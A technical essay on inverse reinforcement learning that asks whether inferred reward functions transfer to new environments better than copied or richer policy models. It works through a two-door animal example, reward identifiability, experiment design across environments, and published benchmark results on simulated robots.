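# Can a rich policy model transfer as well as an inferred reward? Experiments that compare them, and how to choose test environments that tell them apart

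## What rewards, copied policies and richer policy models predict in a new environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. They take a record of behaviour and produce a reward function, which gives each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how much the agent wants it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres to predicting taxi drivers' routes.

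Engineers like inverse reinforcement learning because it saves them from writing a reward function by hand. Scientists can use it to find the reward function that "a natural system" optimises, as Ng and Russell (2000) proposed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples.

A plain record of which action an animal takes in each situation can fit the data as well as a claim about what the animal wants. The usual way to test between them is to change the environment. Someone who has the right reward function can work out what the animal should do now, while the record only repeats the old actions. But researchers now have several models of behaviour that hold no fixed reward and still adapt to new environments. If one of those models predicts the same new behaviour, the correct prediction gives little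 reason to prefer the reward explanation.

### States, policies and rewards in front of two doors

Suppose an animal stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with food, and the right door leads to an empty room. In 100 trials, the animal goes left 95 times.

The standard framework for such a case is the Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state *s* (in front of the doors, in the food room, in the empty room), and the agent takes an action *a* (left or right). The dynamics T(s′|s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes *a* in *s*. A reward function R assigns a number to each state or state-action pair, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward after taking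 *a* in *s*. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q.

There are two ways to model the animal from its 100 trials. The first is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as fitting a policy directly to the observed actions by supervised learning. Here the copied policy is a single number, the 0.95 probability of going left in front of the doors.

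Inverse reinforcement learning looks instead for a reward function that would explain the choices, and for that it needs a rule that links rewards to actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call this rule the model of behaviour. Strict optimality is one candidate, but an animal that strictly prefers the food room would never go right, and this one did so five times. A common alternative makes choices noisy: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where a larger β means more random choices. Under that rule the odds of 95 to 5 fix the gap between the two action values:

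Q(left) − Q(right) = β ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94β.

With β set to 1 and the empty room worth 0, the food room is worth 2.94.

Both models now give the left door a probability of 0.95. They fit the 100 trials equally well, and 100 more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them.

### The transfer argument

Now the experimenter swaps the two rooms while the animal watches. The copied policy still predicts the left door with probability 0.95, because it doesn't depend on what is behind the doors. The reward function still assigns the same values to the rooms, but the left door now leads to the room worth 0 and the right door to the room worth 2.94. Computing a new best policy from the fixed reward and the new dynamics, which is called replanning, therefore gives the right door a probability of 0.95.

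The argument that rewards transfer better than policies goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the reasoning that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to new states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still contrasts a cloned policy, which depends on the dynamics it was trained in, with a reward that can "in principle" carry over to unseen dynamics. The McGill slides call the idea a presupposition, which seems right, because Ng and Russell's phrase is about the best way to define a task, and a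 claim about what is inside a bee needs a further argument.

That further step is an inference from successful prediction. Suppose the reward model gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal going right on the first trial after the swap, and the copied policy gives it 0.05. If the animal goes right, the odds of the reward model over the copied policy increase by a factor of 19, which is strong evidence against the copied policy. The same observation would not change the odds between the reward model and a third model that also gave going right a probability of 0.95.

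(The reward model has a weakness of its own. A reward for the place behind the left door, whichever room happens to be there, fits the original trials just as well and predicts no switch. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a wide class of behavioural models a reward learned under one set of dynamics carries no guarantee under another.)

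### Richer policy models

A rich policy model takes goals, features, predictions or recent history as input, and its behaviour changes when these inputs change. It does not store a single fixed reward. Four kinds of rich policy model are relevant here.

A goal-conditioned policy gives the probability of an action based on both the state and a goal, such as food or water, whereas a copied policy uses only the state. Its behaviour can therefore change immediately when it is given a new goal of a familiar kind.

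Successor features are stored predictions of what an agent will encounter if it keeps to a given policy. The simplest version, the successor representation, is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying those visits by the rewards of the states and adding the results gives the value of an action without any planning. Successor features do the same for properties of states. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with an agent that has learned one policy for opening a drawer, which leads to a fork and a knife, and another for opening a fridge, which leads to an apple and milk. When the new task is to get milk, the agent scores both policies on that task and acts on the better one, without further training. This procedure is called generalised policy improvement.

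A model-based planner stores the environment's dynamics and computes each choice when it is needed. Carvalho and colleagues contrast this with model-free choice, which relies on stored action values or habits. If one route closes, the planner corrects one entry in its model, while a model-free agent has to relearn every stored value that depended on that route.

An in-context learner is trained across many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights, using the history of what has just happened in that task. A similar kind of policy takes the layout as part of its input and is trained on many layouts.

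The table shows what each model stores and which changes it should handle. A new goal means a different target, signaled by a cue or instruction, while a changed reward can be any change in the reward amounts, such as halving the value of food. The entries are predictions based on what the models contain, and experiments may prove them wrong.

| Model | What it stores | What it must receive at test | Changed reward | Changed dynamics | New start state | New goal |
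| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied policy | Action probabilities for each state | Current state | No | No | Only if the record covers it | No |
| Inferred reward with replanning | One fixed reward function | New dynamics | No | Yes, if the reward is right | Yes | No |
| Successor features | Expected later features under one or more policies | New reward weights | Yes, if the features can express it | No, until it relearns | Yes, among states it has covered | Yes, if the features can express it |
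| Goal-conditioned policy | Action probabilities for each state and goal | Goal | Only if it amounts to a familiar kind of goal | No, unless training varied them | Only if training covered it | Yes, for familiar kinds of goal |
| Planner without a fixed reward | Dynamics | Reward or goal, and news of any change in the dynamics | Yes | Yes, once its dynamics are up to date | Yes | Yes |
| In-context learner | Weights from training on many tasks | Recent history in the new task | If training varied it and the history reveals it | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition |

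At the doors, the successor representation behaves much like the copied policy. Its entry for "left" predicts a visit to the food room, because the left door led there in all the trials that built the table. The animal has seen the swap but has not yet walked through a door, and the table changes only when the animal visits a room. In the new arrangement, it therefore still gives the left door a value of 2.94 and a probability of 0.95. If each visit moves an entry halfway towards what the animal finds, one trip through the left door cuts its value to 1.47 and the probability of going left to about 0.81, and a second trip cuts the probability to about 0.68. Given enough trials, most learners end up choosing the right-hand door, which is why the first trial after the change provides so much of the evidence.

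A policy trained on many layouts does better. Suppose its input includes a view of the rooms, and its training data contain animals facing many pairs of doors, with the food sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. If those animals went to the food 95 per cent of the time, then after the swap the policy gives a probability of 0.95 to the door that now leads to the food.

Replanning with the reward gives the same prediction, yet the policy stores no value for food and does no planning. It maps the visible arrangement to a door, and the new arrangement resembles many from its training. The four models make only two different predictions, so the swap rules out the copied policy and the carried-over successor representation but does not distinguish the reward from a policy with broad enough training.

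### Each tradition changes a different thing

People who work on inferred rewards and people who work on successor features both report successful transfer, but they mean different experiments.

Researchers usually test an inferred reward by keeping the reward fixed and changing the dynamics. For example, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the dynamics of either the agent or its surroundings, keeps the goal the same, and trains a new policy on the learned reward without expert demonstrations from the altered setting. Villin and colleagues also use a family of environments that share one reward and differ in their dynamics.

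Successor features are used to transfer to a new reward in the same environment. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2016) defines a task as a particular reward function on a given decision process, so only the reward changes between tasks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also changes only the reward. At test, the agent receives a new reward function, approximates it as a weighted sum of learned features, and acts without further training or planning.

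Each model is therefore tested on a task that its contents equip it to do well. Because the tasks differ, good results on both can't be used to compare the models.

Bobrin and Zisman (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, report that agents built on successor measures (a relative of the successor representation) fail to react when the dynamics change. They added a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to estimate from context which dynamics the agent is facing. The new version adapted to dynamics absent from its training and earned up to twice the return of the baselines. So a "no" in the table applies to a particular design, and a designer can often remove that limitation by giving the model one more input and more varied training.

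The predictions also depend on how the modeller describes the states. Suppose the experimenter moves the food from one room to the other. If the states are "left room" and "right room", the reward has changed. A successor representation that receives the new rewards will switch doors, but a fixed reward on rooms will not. If the states are "with food" and "without food", the dynamics have changed and the rewards have not, so the fixed reward predicts the switch. Because the same event can count as a change of reward or a change of dynamics, a claim that a model transfers across a change of dynamics means little until the modeller has committed to a list of states, preferably before the test.

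The machine-learning tests are also limited as evidence about animals or people. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert follows the optimal policy for one unknown reward under any dynamics they choose. (They extend the results to imperfect experts, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.) Assuming such an expert is sensible for teaching robots, but it means that the expert replans and has a reward by construction. The experiment then shows how well an algorithm recovers that reward, but a scientist studying an animal wants to find out whether it has a fixed reward at all.

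### A planner with a fixed reward is not a rival

Model-based planners are on the list of rich policy models, but they can be the same hypothesis as an inferred reward. An inferred reward predicts behavior only when combined with dynamics, a planning procedure and a rule for noisy choice. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model-based agent as one that computes its policy from an internal model of the dynamics and the reward. If the reward in that model stays the same across environments, the planner combines the same ingredients, and comparing it with the inferred reward does not test two different hypotheses.

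An agent can plan well without having a fixed reward. For example, an instruction may give it a new reward for each task, or its reward may shift with recent experience. Such a planner is a rival to the reward hypothesis because no single reward function describes it across environments. Evidence that an animal plans rather than acts from habit therefore supports the reward hypothesis but does not establish it. One would also have to show that the same reward still predicts the animal's behavior when the environment changes.

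Tests of inferred rewards often replan with the true new dynamics, but an animal can only plan with the dynamics it believes in. If the experimenter had swapped the rooms overnight, an animal that plans, and whose desire for food had not changed, would still have walked to the left door in the morning. The test would have predicted the wrong door because it assumed the animal knew about the swap, even if the inferred reward was correct.

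### Doing as well as the animal, and predicting it

"The reward transferred" can mean that an agent acting on the learned reward did well in the new environment. It can also mean that the learned reward predicted what the subject did there, including its mistakes. A learned reward can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

Arora and Doshi describe two measures. Inverse learning error is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the expert's policy and the learned one. It can be zero even when the policies differ, provided both are optimal. The other measure is the share of demonstrated state-action pairs that the learned policy reproduces. A policy can score high on this measure and still fail at the task, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the whole task but barely lower the percentage.

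Work on transfer mostly measures value. For example, Villin and colleagues minimise the largest loss of value across the available dynamics, measured under the expert's own reward. Value is what matters for a robot. It is hard to compute for an animal, because the scientist can observe the animal's choices but not its true reward.

Suppose that in 100 trials after the swap the animal goes right 70 times and left 30 times, perhaps because it sometimes returns to its old habit. For simplicity, we assume that the trials are independent and that the animal doesn't learn during them. An agent that replans using the inferred reward goes right 95 times, so it collects more food than the animal and easily passes a test based on performance.

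The replanned reward predicts the 100 choices badly. Its log-likelihood (the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those choices, where closer to zero is better) is about −93, worse than a coin toss at −69. It gave the right door such a high probability that each of the 30 lapses lowers its score sharply. The copied policy is far worse, at −211. A model that replans on 72 per cent of trials and repeats the old habit on the rest predicts 70 choices of the right door and scores −61.

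If we assume the animal became noisier after the change and raise β about three and a half times, the replanned reward reaches 70 per cent and the same score of −61. But a modeller who picks the new β or the 72 per cent after seeing the choices is fitting the behaviour. Either number counts as a prediction only if the modeller gets it from earlier trials or other animals, before anyone moves the rooms.

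## Small artificial environments and mazes: when copied policies do as well as inferred rewards

Villin and colleagues compared copied policies with inferred rewards by simulating an expert in small artificial environments. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured how much value it lost in 1,000 environments with new dynamics. The methods that did best inferred a reward from demonstrations in ten different environments. When the demonstrations all came from one environment, the copied policy lost less than the inferred reward, contrary to the argument that inferred rewards transfer better.

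### What one environment reveals about a reward

A reward of 2.94 in the food room explains the animal's choices at the two doors, but so does a preference for the left door itself. If going left has a reward of 2.94 and both rooms have none, the gap between the two action values is the same.

Potential shaping turns one of these rewards into the other. It is a change to a reward function that leaves the best behaviour as it was. The modeller picks any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the new reward as

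R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows and γ is the discount factor. In effect the agent receives each state's potential on the way in and pays it back on the way out. Over a whole run these payments cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no choice can change. At the doors (ignoring discounting), give the food room a potential of 2.94 and every other state a potential of 0. Going through the left door now earns 2.94, and leaving the food room costs 2.94, which cancels the value of the food. What remains is a reward for going left.

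The two rewards predict the same choice only while the left door leads to the food, and they predict opposite choices after the swap. Let *x* be the extra reward for reaching the food room rather than the empty one, and *y* the extra reward for going left rather than right. The original trials show that x + y = 2.94, but they contain no information about x − y, which determines what the animal does after the swap. Villin and colleagues use the term identifiable subspace for the part of a reward that an expert's behaviour in an environment can reveal. In the original trials that part is x + y, however many trials the experimenter runs.

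One of the rewards that fit the trials is the copied policy rewritten as a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of the form β log π(a|s), where the reward for an action is β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy. At the doors, with β = 1, the reward for going left is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than the reward for going right, so this is the going-left reward again.

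An agent that replans with such a reward repeats the copied policy in every environment. The planner in this line of work maximises reward plus β times the entropy (randomness) of its choices, so the value of a state is β log Σ exp(Q/β), summed over the actions. At the last step, Q is just the reward β log π, so the sum is the total of the action probabilities, which is 1, and the value is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for each earlier step. Since every state is worth 0, where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice.

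An inferred reward can therefore make the same predictions as a copied policy, and data from one environment can't rule that reward out. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle the rewards that fit the data. Some methods pick an arbitrary one, some guard against the least favourable one, and some average over them. In the experiments they cite, picking an arbitrary one often fails in new settings.

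### What a second environment adds

Now let the experimenter swap the rooms in full view of the animal and record another 100 trials. The gap in favour of the left door is now y − x. If the animal goes right 95 times, then y − x = −2.94, and the two equations give x = 2.94 and y = 0. If it keeps going left 95 times, x = 0 and y = 2.94. An even split would mean that food and the left door each count for 1.47. (The swap is now part of the training data, so a test of the resulting reward needs a third arrangement.)

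*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) traces the general version of this result to Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022). In an unending, discounted task with 20 states and 5 actions, a reward on state-action pairs is a list of 100 numbers. An expert's behaviour in one environment cannot rule out a 20-dimensional family of changes to that reward, because the modeller can pick one potential per state. A second environment has its own 20-dimensional family. The two environments are different enough if the only change in both families is adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. The behaviour of two experts with the same reward, one in each environment, then determines the reward up to that constant.

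This condition assumes that the modeller knows the experts' policies exactly. Suppose the second arrangement at the doors is the same as the original, except that the rooms are swapped, without the animal seeing, on a random 1 per cent of trials. The gap is now 0.98x + y. An animal that cares only about food would go left with probability 0.947, and one that cares only about the left door would go left with probability 0.950. The two equations still have a unique solution, but an experimenter would need tens of thousands of trials to find it.

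Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more extreme case. In their two training environments, actions have little or no influence on what happens next, so the experts act almost at random. A reward with the wrong sign then explains both experts nearly perfectly, but planning with it in a third environment works badly. They replace the yes-or-no condition with the angles between two families of reward changes, those that the expert's behavior in each environment cannot rule out. The smallest angle is always zero, because both families include adding a constant to the reward. If the second-smallest angle is large, the reward carries over to any dynamics. If even the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment carries over to the other.

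As mentioned earlier, Skalse and Abate showed that a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to transfer to other dynamics. Within their framework, the same holds for a different discount factor. The reward does transfer to new starting states, provided the agent can reach every state in the original environment. Their longer 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the learned reward can be as wrong as their measure allows even if the new dynamics differ only slightly, and in only one state. In 2023 they had presumed that nearly identical dynamics would give similar results.

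The example with the doors shows why. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state and put no limit on its size. In the original trials, the animal never found the empty room after going left, so any reward for that event fits the data, including minus a million. If the event later happens on one in a hundred trips left, that reward lowers the value of going left by 10,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer under small changes because they attach rewards to state-action pairs and limit their size. These restrictions seem reasonable, but they are assumptions about the animal that trials in one environment can't check.

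### The experiment

Villin and colleagues use random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The true reward assigns a random number to each of the 100 state-action pairs, and the simulated expert follows the policy that maximizes that reward plus a bonus for randomness. Training uses ten dynamics. In each of 100 rounds, a method observes one demonstration of 100 steps. Villin and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds.

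The methods differ in which environments their demonstrations come from. For behaviour cloning, ordinary reward learning and GAIL, all 100 demonstrations come from one environment, which the experimenters draw at random from the ten. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. RIME, also an imitation method, fits a single policy to experts in randomly sampled dynamics, so that the policy will tolerate changes. The remaining methods infer a reward from several environments. One cycles through the environments, and another, environment design, comes from Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024). The new active method chooses each environment for the information it should give about the reward, with or without first cycling through the environments as a warm-up.

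Villin and colleagues used the angles described above to build four types of training set: equivalent, similar, uniformly diverse and arbitrarily diverse. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some environments resemble each other and others differ more. The labels are rather loose, since the second angle in the uniformly diverse sets averaged only 0.03 radians, against a target of π/4 (about 0.79). It averaged 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

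When the environments had equivalent dynamics, all the methods performed about equally well on the training set. This is weak evidence about transfer, because ten copies of one environment would count as equivalent, and the computer search that generated the sets started from ten copies. As the sets became more diverse, the methods that learned from one environment stopped improving.

The table gives the results for new dynamics. Each figure is the value lost in the worst of the 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

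| Method | Expert observed in | Used at test | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active reward learning, no warm-up | Chosen environments | New plan for each environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active reward learning with warm-up | Rotation, then chosen | New plan for each environment | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward learning in rotation | All ten in turn | New plan for each environment | 3.15 | 19.59 |
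| Environment design | Chosen environments | New plan for each environment | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | Randomly sampled environments | One fixed policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | One environment | One fixed policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning from one environment | One environment | New plan for each environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One environment | New plan for each environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

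### Why copying beat a reward from one environment

Behaviour cloning lost 17 per cent less than the reward learned from one environment in the uniformly diverse case and 18 per cent less in the arbitrarily diverse case. Still, the reward method had the advantage of computing a new policy for each test environment from the correct dynamics, while the copied policy stayed the same.

This is less surprising given that both methods have to fill in the part of the reward that the data leave open. Copying amounts to choosing the reward in which only the actions are rewarded, so x = 0 at the doors. The algorithm of Villin and colleagues sets the undetermined part to zero, which gives x = y = 1.47 at the doors. After the swap, x and y cancel, so the algorithm predicts that the two doors are equally likely to be chosen. Which method does better depends on what the expert wants. If an animal wants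 only food, the equal odds are closer to the truth than the copied policy, but if it simply likes the left door, the copied policy is exactly right.

The simulated expert was probably closer to the animal that likes the left door. Its true reward assigns a separate number to every action in every state, and those numbers don't change with the dynamics. An action with a high reward in training still has a high reward at test, wherever it now leads. An expert rewarded only at a distant goal would be harder to copy. The test dynamics may also have helped the copied policy. The training dynamics were deterministic, but in the test environments each action leads at random to one of a few states, so the actions differ less in where they lead.

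For an expert of this kind, the value that another policy loses equals the weight on the randomness bonus times the difference in log-probability between that policy and the expert, summed over the policy's own choices and averaged over its runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a general form of this identity. The weight in the simulation was 1/20, so the copied policy's loss of 0.15 corresponds to a difference of 3.0 over 100 choices, or 0.03 per choice. The same calculation gives 2.65 per choice at the doors after the swap. So even in the worst of the 1,000 test environments, the copy stayed much closer to the expert than it would if the two rooms were swapped.

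This identity also means that, for these experts, lost value and difference from the expert's behavior measure the same thing on different scales. This need not be true for a real animal.

### One robust policy, and a reward learned in rotation

In the uniformly diverse case, RIME had a loss of 4.91, compared with 2.86 for the best reward method and 15.05 for behaviour cloning. One fixed policy, with no replanning and no information about the test environment, therefore closed 83 per cent of the gap between behaviour cloning and the best inferred reward. Comparing the inferred reward only with behaviour cloning would suggest that the reward has a large advantage, but most of that advantage disappears when the policy is also learned from several environments.

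In the arbitrarily diverse case, RIME lost 24.47, which is worse than plain copying. A single policy uses the same action probabilities in a given state whatever the dynamics. If the training environments require different actions in that state, the policy has to be a compromise, which presumably suited few of the test environments.

Learning a reward in rotation didn't help much in that case either. The loss was 19.59, compared with 20.01 for a policy copied from a single environment, even though the reward learner was trained on all ten environments and replanned in every test environment. Only the methods that chose their environments did clearly better than copying. When the training environments differ unevenly, an inferred reward's advantage may come from choosing where to observe the expert.

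All these figures come from the worst of 1,000 environments, so they don't show how the methods compare in a typical one. A fixed policy that matched the expert in 999 environments and failed in the other one would score badly.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss of their method in any environment P is at most about

d⋆d_U/(nm) + g⊥(P)B²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *n* is the number of rounds and *m* the number of demonstrations per round. The number of independent directions of the reward that the training environments reveal between them is d_U, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also reflects how variable the expert's runs are. *B* limits the size of the reward. Finally, g⊥(P) measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P depends on directions of the reward that no training environment reveals.

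More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Only a different training environment reduces the second term, which Villin and colleagues call a transfer bias and use to explain why reward learning from one environment stalls. In the door example, a million trials with the food on the left would give a very precise estimate of x + y but would not show what the animal will do after the swap.

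The active method tries to pick environments that fill such gaps. After each demonstration, it estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each available environment depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then requests the next demonstration in the environment where this dependence is greatest. In the uniformly diverse sets, its choices were close to simple rotation. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on the five environments most similar to the rest and on the most isolated one. On those training sets, using rotation throughout ended with about three times the active method's loss.

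As Villin and colleagues describe it, Buening and colleagues' method instead chooses environments where the current reward estimate should perform worst. Buening and colleagues had found that this gave more transferable rewards than choosing environments at random, and from fewer demonstrations. In this comparison, it beat rotation in the arbitrarily diverse case, but its loss was larger than the active method's.

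Someone studying an animal may need to choose every environment before the experiment starts. Villin and colleagues also tested a version that chooses them all in advance. In the arbitrarily diverse case, its best variant lost 12.64, compared with 12.40 when the same selection rule could use each demonstration before choosing the next environment. In a maze task, however, choosing in advance did worse than rotation, so it isn't a safe default.

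### What an unsolvable maze reveals

The mazes are 7 by 7 grids, with four moves and a waiting action. Only waiting on one of three goal squares earns a reward. Each set contains 100 mazes with the same start and goals but different walls, and the walls block every goal in roughly a third of them. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the level rotation reached with 100.

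It often selected mazes with no solution. These mazes can't show which goal the expert prefers, but they can separate two explanations for why it walks to a goal in an ordinary maze. The expert may want the goal itself, or each square along the way may give slightly more reward than the one before. Potential shaping can turn a goal reward into these rising rewards. When walls block every goal, an expert following rising rewards would still settle on the best square it could reach. The simulated expert wandered evenly among the squares it could reach, which shows that they all give the same reward.

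With an animal, this would work only if it knew the goals were out of reach. Otherwise it might linger at a new wall, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude the squares there were rewarding in themselves.

The maze results that Villin and colleagues discuss compare ways of choosing mazes for reward learning. They are useful for designing experiments, but they don't settle whether an inferred reward predicts behaviour better than a policy does. Comparing the two in these mazes would have been useful, because a reward found only at the goals should be a harder test for a copied policy than the random rewards were.

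### The policy that nobody tested

The methods in the table differ in the information they received as well as in the kind of model they used. For each test environment, the reward methods planned with the correct dynamics, given as 2,000 probabilities (20 possible next states for each of 100 state-action pairs). Behaviour cloning and RIME received none of these, so their policies could not respond to a change in the dynamics. Some of the reward methods' advantage may therefore come simply from knowing about the change.

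A fairer comparison would use a policy that takes a description of the dynamics as an extra input and is trained on the same demonstrations. Villin and colleagues did not test one. They mention such policies only as future work, to save computation, because reward learning across many environments needs a separate optimal policy for each.

If this policy had also lost about 2.86 in the uniformly diverse case, the advantage over RIME would have come from knowing the dynamics, and the result would give no reason to prefer the reward. If its loss had stayed near 4.91 despite the extra information, that would be evidence that inferring a reward and planning with it uses information in the demonstrations that fitting a policy misses. The arbitrarily diverse case would make these two outcomes easier to tell apart, since RIME lost almost twice as much there as the best reward method.

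A fixed policy planned from the inferred reward would be a useful comparison too. The modeller would use the reward to find the single policy that performs best on average over many dynamics, then deploy it without any information about the test environment. If this policy did no better than RIME, the reward methods' lead would be due to replanning with the correct dynamics.

With only ten training environments, the policy that receives the dynamics would probably do badly. It would have ten examples of how the expert's behaviour depends on the dynamics, all of them deterministic, and would then be tested on random dynamics. A failure would show that ten examples are too few for it, but not that no policy can do the job. Repeating the test with 100 and then 1,000 training environments would be more informative, because it would show whether the gap between the policy and the inferred reward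 closes. If it did, the reward's advantage would be that it needs fewer environments, since the policy would predict just as well after training on enough of them.

Even then, the reward methods would have another advantage, because the simulated expert plans exactly as they assume, including the amount of randomness, while a policy fitted to demonstrations has to learn the effects of this planning from the data.

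## Simulated robots with altered bodies: inferred rewards that fail to transfer

Several groups have tested reward transfer on the same simulated four-legged robot, the ant. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained an ant to run forwards and inferred a reward from its behaviour. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move, according to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same test. The healthy ant ran sideways, but the altered one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

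Fu and colleagues also used a small maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around is on the left during training and on the right at test.

Both tests are harder for a copied policy than the random environments in the last section, because the old actions no longer achieve the goal. The tests were also hard for some inferred rewards.

### How a reward can turn into the old policy

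The method of Fu and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two networks against each other. A policy generates behaviour, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert rather than from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

Here π is the current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. The policy learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term is the usual bonus for randomness, so f serves as the reward.

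Training settles when the policy matches the expert so closely that the discriminator does no better than chance, which means D = 1/2 everywhere. Putting 1/2 into the formula gives exp f(s, a) = π(a|s). The learned reward is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the copied policy rewritten as a reward, as in the last section.

Under the noisy choice rule with β = 1, that logarithm equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state. This difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, with the bonus for randomness included in the average.

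In the two-door example, the advantage of going left includes the value of the food that the left door used to lead to. An agent trained on that advantage gets the same reward for going left wherever the door now leads. Similarly, a simulated ant trained on the advantage is rewarded for joint movements that suited a body with four working legs.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' solution is to split f into two parts:

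f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward used in the new environment. It depends only on the state, so it can't reward an action directly. The rest has the form of potential shaping, and the experimenter discards it after training.

This works because, in a deterministic environment with a true reward r that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). That has the same form as f, so g can match r while h matches V. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided training finds the best f and the states are sufficiently linked. Conversely, they prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any inferred reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

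Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. The two rooms are linked because the animal can enter either one from in front of the doors. But if each room leads only back to the front, nothing links the front to the rooms. Ignoring discounting, a modeller could then add 1 to the reward for standing in front of the doors and subtract 1 from the reward for each room without changing the predictions for the original task. The two rewards would give different predictions about whether the animal would rather wait outside if it could. Letting it wait during training would link the front to the rooms.

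Restricting the reward to states assumes that the expert doesn't prefer any action for its own sake. In the door example, this sets y, the extra reward for going left, to 0, so x, the extra reward for the food room, must be 2.94. If the animal actually likes the left door, the state-only reward still fits the original trials perfectly but predicts the wrong door after the swap.

Restricting the inferred reward to depend only on the state makes a large difference to transfer when the true reward also has that form. Fu and colleagues compared state-only and state-action rewards in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward depended only on the state. The state-only version recovered that reward, and planning with it was optimal under new dynamics. Planning with the state-action version did only slightly better than acting at random.

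### Scores on the disabled ant

Three later papers used the same ant test. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) ran AIRL with both kinds of reward. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) adjusted a state-only reward until the learner visited the same states as the expert. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable.

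Each score in the table is the true reward the disabled ant received. The last column compares it with a policy trained directly on the true reward, which scored between 315 and 433, depending on the paper.

| Paper | Model transferred | Score | Share of the score with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 | Below zero |
| Fu and colleagues | State-only reward (AIRL) | 130.3 | 41% |
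| Qureshi and colleagues | State-only reward (AIRL) | 175.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | State-action reward (AIRL) | 46.1 | 11% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | State-action reward with empowerment | 348.4 | 81% |
| Ni and colleagues | State-only reward (f-IRL) | 141.1 | 45% |
| Zeng and colleagues | State-only reward (maximum likelihood) | 187.7 | 59% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reward from IQ-Learn | −1.0 | Below zero |

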